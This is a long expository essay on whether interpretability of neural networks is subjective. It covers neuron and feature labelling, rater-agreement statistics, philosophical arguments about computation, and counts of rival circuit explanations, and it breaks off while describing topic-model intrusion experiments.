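# Is Interpretability Subjective? Whether People Agree When They Interpret the Same Model or Theory

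## What the claim says and how agreement is measured

Interpretability research is the part of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained model does and how. It is needed because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and a person cannot read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Researchers instead look at which inputs activate which parts of the network and describe what they think each part does. People often call the results subjective, meaning that different people, or one person on different days, interpret the same model differently. This criticism combines several claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

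Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to describe neurons in image-processing networks. A neuron is a single unit of a network, and its output varies with the input. For each neuron, a worker saw the fifteen images that raised its output most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and summed up in one sentence what those regions showed. The three workers who described neuron 1335 in a late layer of ResNet, a widely used image classifier, wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". But all three descriptions of neuron 212 in AlexNet, an older network, were some version of the legs of animals.

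Each of these phrases is an interpretation, which is a person's statement of what a model, or a part of it, does or represents. An explanation is an account or display that someone offers to help another person understand the model or one of its outputs. The fifteen images are not enough to determine which description of the ResNet neuron is best, but new images might be. If a bicycle chain on a white table raises the neuron's output and a coiled brown snake does not, then "brown snakes" is a bad interpretation, however many people wrote it down. In a prediction test like this, someone uses the interpretation to predict what the neuron will do on inputs nobody has tried yet.

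### The objects people interpret

Single neurons can be hard to name because some appear to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. A person who labels a neuron "chains, poles and animals" may be describing a polysemantic neuron accurately, or may have missed a shape that all three share. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a pattern inside the network that they take to represent one concept, and it may involve many neurons.

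The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *DECODE*. Let x be the list of numbers in one layer of a language model as it processes a piece of text. The autoencoder computes a longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns every negative number into zero, and then tries to reconstruct x as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features, so typically fewer than 1% of them are active on any one input. In the model they studied, Gemma-2-9b, x has 3,584 entries and f has 16,384.

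The recipe produces features without names. A person, or now usually another language model, has to read passages that activate a feature and guess what they have in common. For example, "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" suggest mathematics, and "freind", "adress" and "recieve" suggest misspellings. Kim and colleagues stress that there is no answer key for these guesses.

Researchers also interpret larger and smaller things. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that, on someone's account, carry out one computation together. People often draw it as a diagram, and then have to label each feature in the diagram before they can say what the whole does. The labels depend on a prior decision about evidence: in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the instructions to the labelling model give most weight to the text that activates a feature, and allow the surrounding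 prompt only to settle ambiguities. Two people who weighed the same evidence differently could disagree for that reason alone. Feature attribution, finally, concerns a single output. It gives each part of the input, such as each word of a film review, a score for how much it contributed, and usually displays the scores as highlighting. (The "features" here are pieces of the input, an unlucky clash of vocabulary.)

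### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who calls interpretability subjective may mean any of the following.

- Different people interpret the same object differently when they have the same evidence (between-person variation).
- One person interprets the same object differently on different occasions (within-person variation).
- Whether an explanation succeeds depends on who receives it and for what purpose (audience-relativity).
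- Several different interpretations satisfy all the accepted tests for the same model equally well (non-identifiability).
- There is no fact for an interpretation to be right about.

The no-fact claim has the most serious consequences. If it were true, choosing between descriptions of a neuron would be a matter of taste, with no correct answer. People usually cite the other four claims as evidence for it, but none of them entails it.

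Disagreement between people is the weakest of the four as evidence, because people often disagree about plain matters of fact. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reasons people label texts differently. Some people make mistakes because they misread the instructions or lose attention. Some texts leave out information readers need, such as who is speaking, and readers fill the gap in different ways. Other texts are clear but allow more than one valid judgement. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", for example, but people differ over whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. Only clear cases of this last kind of disagreement give the no-fact claim any support, and we can't tell why people disagree just by counting how often they do. The snake-and-chain neuron looks to me like a clear case of missing information.

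 Fifteen pictures are few, and the workers took about half a minute over each neuron.

A change of mind is no better as evidence, since the second opinion may be more accurate. One of the experts who tested Kim and colleagues' software was judging whether some machine-written descriptions fitted feature 10361. The expert read a summary of them, "missing", looked for that idea in the activating passages, found little sign of it, and marked the descriptions as needing revision. Later in the session, the expert looked more closely, noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", and recognised the same idea in other words. The expert then reversed the verdict, which counts as within-person variation even though it corrected an error.

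An explanation can describe a model perfectly and still fail a reader, because whether it succeeds depends on the audience. Once the reader and the task are fixed, its success is a matter of fact. Similarly, chocolate is toxic to dogs but not to people, and that isn't a matter of opinion.

Non-identifiability comes closest to showing that there is nothing for an interpretation to be right about. If two interpretations pass every test that researchers accept, no available evidence favours either. But the accepted tests may be too weak, and a better one may later separate the two. The interpretations may also be the same account in different words, or both be true at different levels of detail, as "long, thin objects" and "snakes and chains" could be. The lack of a test that separates them would show that there is nothing to be right about only with a further premise, that nothing is true of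 a network beyond what tests can show. Some philosophers would accept that premise, but it needs its own argument.

The no-fact claim also needs narrowing before anyone can assess it. Anyone who runs the same ResNet on the same photograph gets the same output from neuron 1335, so the claim can only concern how to describe the neuron's outputs in words. Even then, it fails for some neurons. Each neuron in the final layer of an image classifier stands by design for one class of object, and *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses the class names as the correct answers when scoring automatic descriptions. A defender of the claim has to limit it to the hidden layers, where no designer assigned the neurons their roles.

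Agreement also doesn't show that there is a fact to agree on. Generations of stargazers have agreed on the outline of the Plough, but the outline isn't a property of the stars, which lie at different distances and have no connection with the farm tool. Kim and colleagues have a similar worry that several language models may describe a feature in the same way because they share a bias.

### Where the claim comes from

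Part of the trouble is that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term, as Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Either everyone agreed on the meaning but nobody had written it down, or the term was ill-defined. Lipton's survey of the literature suggested the latter, and Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept".

One family of meanings concerns transparency, or how the model works. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. The other family covers post-hoc explanations, such as a heat map over an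 image or a list of similar past cases. These explanations are produced after training and may be useful without revealing how the model works.

This analysis resolves much apparent disagreement. The popular view that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks holds for algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs may be neither simulatable nor decomposable, and its weights can be fragile. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk model, the association with vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or weak immunity. Two people who argue over whether such a model is interpretable may disagree only about what the word means, which they could avoid by fixing a definition before making the claim. Lipton concedes some subjectivity in what counts as a "reasonable" time to simulate a model, but says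 that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...", and many later writers start from this definition. It doesn't specify which human, and they list the user's expertise and available time among the things likely to change what kind of explanation is needed. Interpretability in this sense is relative to people, but it isn't a matter of taste, because it can be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized existing evaluations for relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", though they granted that such impressions had some value because humans are the right test subjects. They proposed replacing impressions with evidence at several levels of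 realism, for instance by checking whether people can predict a model's output from its explanation.

A year later, *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguished the explanation a system provides from the interpretation, which is the understanding someone gains from it. The paper names six roles around a machine-learning system: its creators, the operators who use it directly, the executors who make decisions with its help, the people subject to those decisions, the people whose data went into training, and examiners such as auditors. One person can hold several roles, and the goals of different roles can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better risk score, while the lender may fear that an applicant who knows this will game the system. The two could agree completely about what the model computes and still rate the same explanation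 very differently, a difference due only to audience-relativity.

The claim now often appears as an untested caveat. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared three feature-attribution methods on a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and warned in the limitations section that users "may interpret the same explanation differently" depending on their expectations and knowledge. Kancharla cites no source for this, and the study included no formal human evaluation, so it could not test whether users differ. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, similarly lists confirmation bias and over-interpretation among the field's limits. These warnings are reasonable, but repeating them adds no evidence and leaves open how large the differences are.

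### Faithfulness and plausibility

A second distinction is between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second, trained on human players' explanations, generates explanations for them. These explanations may sound right because they resemble what people say, even if the first model chose its actions on quite different grounds.

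Readers can also make this slip. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants looked at scores for how much each input had contributed to a prediction. Four of them took the size and sign of a score to show what would happen if that input changed. But an input's contribution to the current prediction differs from the effect of changing that input. For example, a high income may count in favour of a loan even when a higher one would make no difference.

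Kancharla's study shows how easily faithfulness and plausibility can be confused. It defines faithfulness as how well the highlighted words match features that "plausibly influence" the prediction, and it counts agreement with human intuition as a separate merit. A method that highlights "wonderful" in a favourable review will do well on both, whatever the model relied on. When people agree that an explanation is good, they may be agreeing only that it is plausible. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) concludes that researchers should not rely on users' satisfaction ratings without also using objective measures. However, its participants had neither machine-learning expertise nor knowledge of the domain, and experts' ratings may be more informative.

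### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of objects to which two raters give the same answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students sorted 500 features into categories and agreed on 86% of them. Whether that is impressive depends on how the features are spread across the categories. If nearly all of them belonged to one category, two people who labelled at random, using each category about as often as it occurs, would agree about as much. McHugh, in an article on rater reliability in *Biochemia Medica*, credits the statistician Jacob Cohen with the point that raters who do not know the answer will still agree some of the time.

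Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two raters sort 100 features into "interpretable" and "not interpretable".

| | B: interpretable | B: not interpretable | Total |
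|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretable | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A: not interpretable | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 features, so p_o is 0.85. The chance level, p_e, is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept the same totals. Both would then say "interpretable" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656, and both "not interpretable" with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156, so p_e is about 0.781. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31, which means the raters' agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect.

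If the raters still split on 15 features but agree that 43 are interpretable and 42 are uninterpretable, agreement is still 85%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.70. *Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) lists this dependence on how common each answer is as a limitation of kappa. For example, *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection* reports that experts checking health websites against a code of conduct agreed on one criterion 79.63% of the time, with a kappa (in a version for several raters) of −0.113. It concludes that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion. But a low kappa can also reveal a real problem. In the original invented table, at least one rater rejected 20 features and both rejected only 5. If the purpose is to find the uninterpretable features, the raters are doing badly, and the 85% hides it. Either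 statistic can mislead on its own, so it is best to have the whole table.

Verbal labels for kappa are given too much weight. The best-known set, by Landis and Koch in 1977, calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch stated clearly that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out before using them. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, also prints a scale by Altman, on which a kappa of 0.1 is "poor" rather than "slight" and 0.7 is "good" rather than "substantial". The page notes that how much agreement is good enough depends on the use. Kim and colleagues describe their experts' kappas of 0.481 to 0.663 as moderate to substantial, but those labels are only a convention for describing the numbers.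 The labels are also unreliable for comparing studies. The two invented cases above have the same number of split decisions, but one would be labelled "fair" and the other "substantial".

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a five-point scale, where ratings of 4 and 5 are close. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators rated how plausible the interpretations of 40 features were and reached a weighted kappa of 0.841. On categorical labels they agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.576. The two kappas aren't directly comparable, because only the weighted one counts close ratings as partial agreement. The 0.841 also measures agreement about interpretations that somebody else supplied, and two people may both accept a description that neither would have written.

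Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and several kinds of scale, and can handle missing ratings. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with the size of each disagreement measured by a distance rule that suits the scale. The choice of statistic still affects the result. Three people rated how severe each oddity was in *CAVE* (2025), a dataset of pictures with something odd in them. Their ratings gave an alpha of 0.62 and a Gwet's AC2 of 0.58. AC2's estimate of chance agreement depends less on how common each rating is.

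For continuous scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the objects being rated, rather than from differences between raters and noise. If the variance between features is 4 and everything else contributes 1, the correlation is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same raters score features that are all about equally clear, with a variance between them of only 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, because the features differ less, even though raters and noise still contribute 1.

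Test-retest agreement uses the same statistics to compare one person's answers on two occasions, ideally far enough apart that the person has forgotten the earlier ones. Without it, differences between people are hard to interpret. If someone matches their own earlier answers with a kappa of only 0.6, a kappa of 0.6 between that person and a colleague isn't evidence that the two see things differently, because ordinary inconsistency could explain all of their disagreement.

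These statistics measure how closely raters agree, not whether they are right, so two raters who apply the same mistaken rule will reach a kappa of 1. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a review for medical readers, sets correctness aside at the outset and considers only agreement.

When people give free descriptions, somebody has to decide whether two phrases amount to the same answer before anyone can calculate agreement. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) uses a language model to classify each pair of labels as "same", "compatible" (one is a narrower version of the other, or both are partly right), or "different". "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" are compatible under that rule but would count as a disagreement if the labels had to mean the same thing. The ResNet neuron can therefore be evidence for or against variation between people, depending on the rule.

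Automatic measures of text similarity avoid the need for human judgement but have their own problems. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* compared automatic descriptions with human descriptions collected by Hernandez and colleagues, and found that describing every neuron with the single word "depictions" scored better than any real method. The paper suggests that noise and disagreement among the human descriptions may be the cause, and judges the collection unreliable as an answer key.

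Two people could give a feature the same label, and so score as perfect agreement, without saying what distinguishes it from other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed 722 features that people had labelled by hand, in about three words each on average. Of these features, 82.1% shared their label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared it with nine or more others. On average, a label narrowed the possibilities to the equivalent of about seven features.

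## Arguments from theory: whether a network has one correct interpretation

Measuring how much people agree on an interpretation cannot show whether there is a fact that could make it correct. Long before anyone labelled a network's features, philosophers debated the more general question of whether there is a fact about what a physical object computes. If we can describe any physical object as carrying out any computation, then what we say a neural network computes reflects only our choice of description.

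### Whether a rock computes

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof before arguing against it. Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and the object is a rock, observed from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because outside radiation and gravity keep altering it. Putnam groups the states it passes through in the first minute under the name s1, those of the second minute under s2, and so on to s7. He then defines state a as "any of s1, s3, s5 or s7" and state b as "any of s2, s4 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock goes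 through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence. The method works for any automaton that takes no input and any object that never returns to the same total physical state.

Two years later, Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* made much the same argument about a wall. He argued that the wall is running Wordstar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

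Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. A real word processor would also have responded correctly to keys that nobody pressed. The rock's sequence of states over the seven minutes depended on the conditions that happened to hold, and a slight change in its surroundings might have put it in a state other than b. If the automaton has states that this run never reached, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. On Chalmers's account, an object implements a computation only if its states would follow one another as the rules require, however it came to be in them and whatever input it was given.

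Chalmers shows that this condition is easier to meet than it seems. An object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings meets it for every automaton without inputs. If the automaton has inputs and outputs, the object must at least behave correctly, but if it also keeps a record of everything it has received, it again implements every automaton with that behaviour. A machine that always prints 0 and keeps such a record would then count as one that tests each input for primality and prints 0 regardless of the result. Chalmers therefore adds that the states must have parts, that each part must occupy its own region of the object, and that the rules must hold for every combination of the parts. An arbitrary mapping can still satisfy these requirements, but only if the object grows exponentially. With three parts, it triples in size at every step, and after a hundred steps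 it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers thinks that even this object should not count as an implementation, but leaves open what condition would exclude it.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the states the automaton goes through on one particular run. This may matter in the philosophy of mind, but it hardly matters to someone interpreting a network, who can always run it again on a different input.

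Searle's other argument is harder to answer. He concedes that a stricter definition of computation would probably rule out the claim that the wall runs Wordstar. But he argues that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A voltage in a circuit counts as a 0 or a 1 only because somebody treats it that way, so computation is always relative to an observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) disputes his arguments for this claim. Even if Searle is right, his view implies little about whether people who study the same network will disagree. Chip engineers have already decided which voltages stand for which numbers, and everyone who studies a network starts from the same numbers. People can also be wrong about things that depend on observers. A banknote has value only because people treat it as money, but if one person thinks it is a ten and another thinks it is a twenty,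 at least one of them is wrong.

Chalmers grants that most objects implement more than one automaton and that an observer may choose which to describe, but each description is still either correct or incorrect. Shagrir argues that implementing several automata at once undermines the idea that running the right computation is enough for having a mind.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position between the view that patterns exist independently of observers and the view that they exist only for an observer. His subject is beliefs, but he illustrates the position with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed them all as five black bars on white and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, sending "ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for the following dots" takes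 fewer. In the noisiest picture, the list of exceptions is so long that this description is no shorter. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

On Dennett's view, observers differ in which patterns they notice, and creatures with other senses or interests might notice ones we miss, but noticing a pattern doesn't make it real. Several descriptions may each compress the same data, so his criterion allows more than one correct interpretation while ruling out many incorrect ones.

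### Counting the explanations of one small network

Chalmers and Dennett leave open how many correct descriptions a neural network has and whether they conflict. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them by training networks so small that a computer could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation had to state which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses to compute XOR, and where in the network each gate is. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they named different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

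They tried the two usual ways to look for such an explanation. The first starts by finding a part of the network that can do the computation. They removed some neurons and connections, ran what was left on its own, and checked whether it still gave the network's answers. If it never erred, it was a perfect circuit. They then labelled each neuron in it with a gate, by deciding which levels of activity count as 0 and which as 1. The labels have to be consistent, which means that applying the gate to the labelled inputs gives the same result as letting the network compute the neuron's activity and labelling that.

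The other way is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. Researchers test a proposed match with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, save the activity of the neurons thought to hold some value, and paste that activity into a run on a second input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which they do. This is close to what Chalmers asked for, since it tests what would have happened if the network had been in a different state.

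The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in all. The search in the other direction started with algorithms and looked for places in the network where they fitted. It tried only two of the possible algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect accuracy, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

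A small invented example shows how one neuron can have two labels. Neuron h1 adds the two inputs, h2 is active only when both are 1, and h3 is active only when both are 0. The output is (1 + h1 − 3·h2 − h3) / 2.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

h1 is an OR gate if we set the threshold between "off" and "on" below 1, and an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. Both interpretations are consistent, because in each case the on/off labels of the three neurons determine the output. The AND interpretation is possible only because the network has a spare neuron, h3. If we removed h3 and adjusted the output to h1 − 2·h2, the AND interpretation would fail, because every neuron would be labelled "off" for both the inputs 0, 0 and the inputs 0, 1, although the outputs differ.

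Méloux and colleagues found the same tendency on a larger scale. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. These figures exclude networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. This is some reason for caution in applying these results to large models, which do many things at once. But when they trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

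These totals are too low, because the searches in the larger experiment skipped circuits that used most of the network, and the labelling never allowed a gate to be spread over several neurons. But many of the "incompatible" explanations put the same algorithm in different places, and in a network with redundant parts the algorithm may well be in both places. The totals are counts of the explanations that passed the tests, so 45,543 is not an estimate of how many opinions informed people might hold.

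### How much freedom to allow the mapping

Any such count depends on which mappings researchers allow between the network's activity and the algorithm's states. Features are often spread over many neurons, so researchers commonly apply a linear map to the activity, in effect rotating the axes used to measure it, and look for the algorithm's variables along the new axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

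Their answer is a theorem. With no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, and passes every interchange intervention. The proof needs five assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can;
- every layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output;
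- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption plays the same role as the record of inputs in Chalmers's zero-printing machine. If every input leaves a distinct mark, a sufficiently elaborate mapping can assign any intermediate state to that mark. Chalmers prevented this by requiring each part of the computation to have its own region, and he saw that without some such rule an arbitrary global mapping would make it possible again. In a neural network, the corresponding rule would be that each variable has its own neurons. Researchers gave up that rule for good reasons, but the theorem shows that unless they replace it, they lose this protection against arbitrary mappings.

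In practice, the trick also works when the last assumption fails. In one task, Sutter and colleagues had language models from the Pythia family complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second half of the sentence repeats or reverses the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly fitted even untrained models with random weights.

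An untrained model has learned no algorithm, so this one must have come from the map, a neural network that was itself trained on examples. Other results also suggest that the map supplies the algorithm. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. In a different task, which asks whether two pairs of objects match, accuracy for one of the three candidate algorithms stayed at about 50% with every map tested, apparently because the most flexible map was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but doesn't guarantee that training on a limited number of examples will find it.

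Dennett discussed a smaller version of this problem. Someone could describe a noisy picture very briefly by naming it F and sending only that letter. Dennett answers that the name is short only because the receiver already has a codebook, and a codebook for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures. Likewise, a measure of an interpretation's complexity should include the map. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) develops this idea into a stricter criterion than Dennett's, on which a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute an interpretation on which it has that pattern. A simple algorithm that matches a network only through an eight-layer map would do badly on this criterion.

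Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and note that an earlier debate over simpler tools did not settle how to do this. They found that the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope if the maps were finding something in the model. They were inclined to take this as support for linear maps in this case, but say they can't justify that formally.

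### Something to be faithful to

The case that interpretations can be right starts with researchers' access to the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the network. They argue that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output.

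Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer closely match the network's activity at that layer, over a specified range of inputs. Matching the outputs is not enough. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods always produce the same output, but an account of one would be an unfaithful account of the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for causal explanations inside networks, as requiring falsifiable explanations, so an account that no experiment could count against would not qualify.

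They treat the claim that people can understand the algorithms in networks as a separate conjecture, on which the field depends. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher likewise separated explanation from a listener's understanding in 2021. If that separation holds, the fact that two readers understand one explanation differently does not show that the network lacks a correct explanation.

The definition alone doesn't rule out the 45,543 explanations. An explanation made of AND and OR gates assigns zeros and ones to a layer, while the network assigns it decimal numbers, so someone has to choose how to translate between them before measuring how closely they match. An exact copy of the network would match perfectly but explain nothing. Even if the ur-explanation is unique, several simplified versions of it may be equally close.

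*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as an estimate that, like a survey result, is uncertain and can be wrong. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported that regions of the salmon's brain responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for them.

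The paper cites similar findings in interpretability, where sparse autoencoders produce apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights, and heat maps over images can look just as sensible after someone has scrambled the classifier's weights. It also reports new tests with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Only the middle layers beat the random copies at identifying parts of speech. In a different model, the final layers clearly beat random copies at predicting the latitude and longitude of places.

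The probes detected real information about parts of speech, but it would be a mistake to attribute it to something the network learned. Much of this information is present in the words before the network processes them, and it remains after they pass through random layers. So a convincing explanation of a random network may be false, or it may correctly answer a different question from the one its author had in mind.

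To keep such questions apart, the paper asks researchers to fix three things: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = E over q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone has agreed to ignore. The paper accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes, but it calls finding the best explanation an "objective inference problem" once the three choices are made. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report them all.

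A simple example shows how much depends on the questions. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Each of the four candidate circuits treats the nodes it leaves out as fixed at 0.

| Circuit | Gives the network's output | Correct when someone forces A to 1 | Correct when someone forces B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | no | no | no |
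| A only | yes | yes | no |
| B only | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | yes |

If the only test is reproducing the output, three of the four circuits pass. Preferring simpler circuits makes things worse, because it leaves a tie between A and B and rules out the circuit that includes both. When the test also includes the two interventions, only that circuit passes. Asking more questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer all of them correctly.

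### From several interpretations to subjectivity

Interpretation may not be subjective even if many interpretations pass the same test, and the small examples show several reasons why. Suppose one researcher says that the network above works through A, and another says it works through B. If each means only that the node is sufficient to produce the output, they are making different claims and both are right. If each means that the network depends on that node alone, forcing the other node to 1 proves both wrong, and the test they passed was too weak.

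The neuron h1 in the XOR example is a different kind of case, because a finer description resolves the disagreement. The neuron counts how many inputs are 1. One person calls it an OR gate and another calls it an AND gate because they draw the line between "off" and "on" in different places, and no experiment on the full network will make either of them change their label. But "at least one" and "both" are coarse summaries of the count, so anyone who sees the count can derive both labels and say when each is useful.

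The counts also aren't evidence about whether people agree, because a computer, not human interpreters, listed all the candidates in the XOR network. If everyone in the field used the same software with the same default settings, they might all report the same circuit out of the 85 just because of those settings.

The explanation people need depends on the questions they choose, and a defender of the no-fact claim might cite this as support. For example, an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know every pathway that can produce it, while someone who only wants to predict the output can ignore the spare ones. But either of them can still be given a wrong explanation, so the example shows only that different audiences need different explanations. Researchers can also choose questions that favour a pet explanation, which the framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*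 doesn't prevent, though it does require them to disclose their questions. To support the claim that there is no fact, someone would need to find at least two explanations that conflict, answer the same questions, and can't be separated by any possible experiment on the network. Méloux and colleagues showed that many explanations survive the tests researchers now use, but they did not look for such a pair.

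This may not help much with large networks. In the example with A and B, we knew in advance which two interventions would separate the candidates. In a real model, redundant pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the experiments that would reveal them. Two careful researchers could then hold different explanations for years, each with good evidence, because neither has thought to intervene on the part of the network that would settle the question.

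## Experiments in which people say what part of a model does

The thousands of rival explanations of the XOR network came from a computer search, so they don't show how much people differ when they look at the same part of a model. Experiments that test this differ widely in how much freedom they give participants. In some, people choose between two pictures. In others, they pick a label from a short list, and in a few they group and name things however they like. If interpretations depend mainly on the interpreter, people should agree less when they have more freedom, because a narrow question leaves little room for personal judgement.

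### Picking from fixed answers

The oldest of these experiments studied topic models, a standard tool of the 2000s for sorting large collections of text. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of words with probabilities. The topics have no labels, so a person who reads "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" has to supply the label "art", much as people label features today.

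In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether these lists make sense to readers. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an "intruder" that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, and shuffled the six. Workers on Mechanical Turk then had to find the intruder. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess when the list is "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

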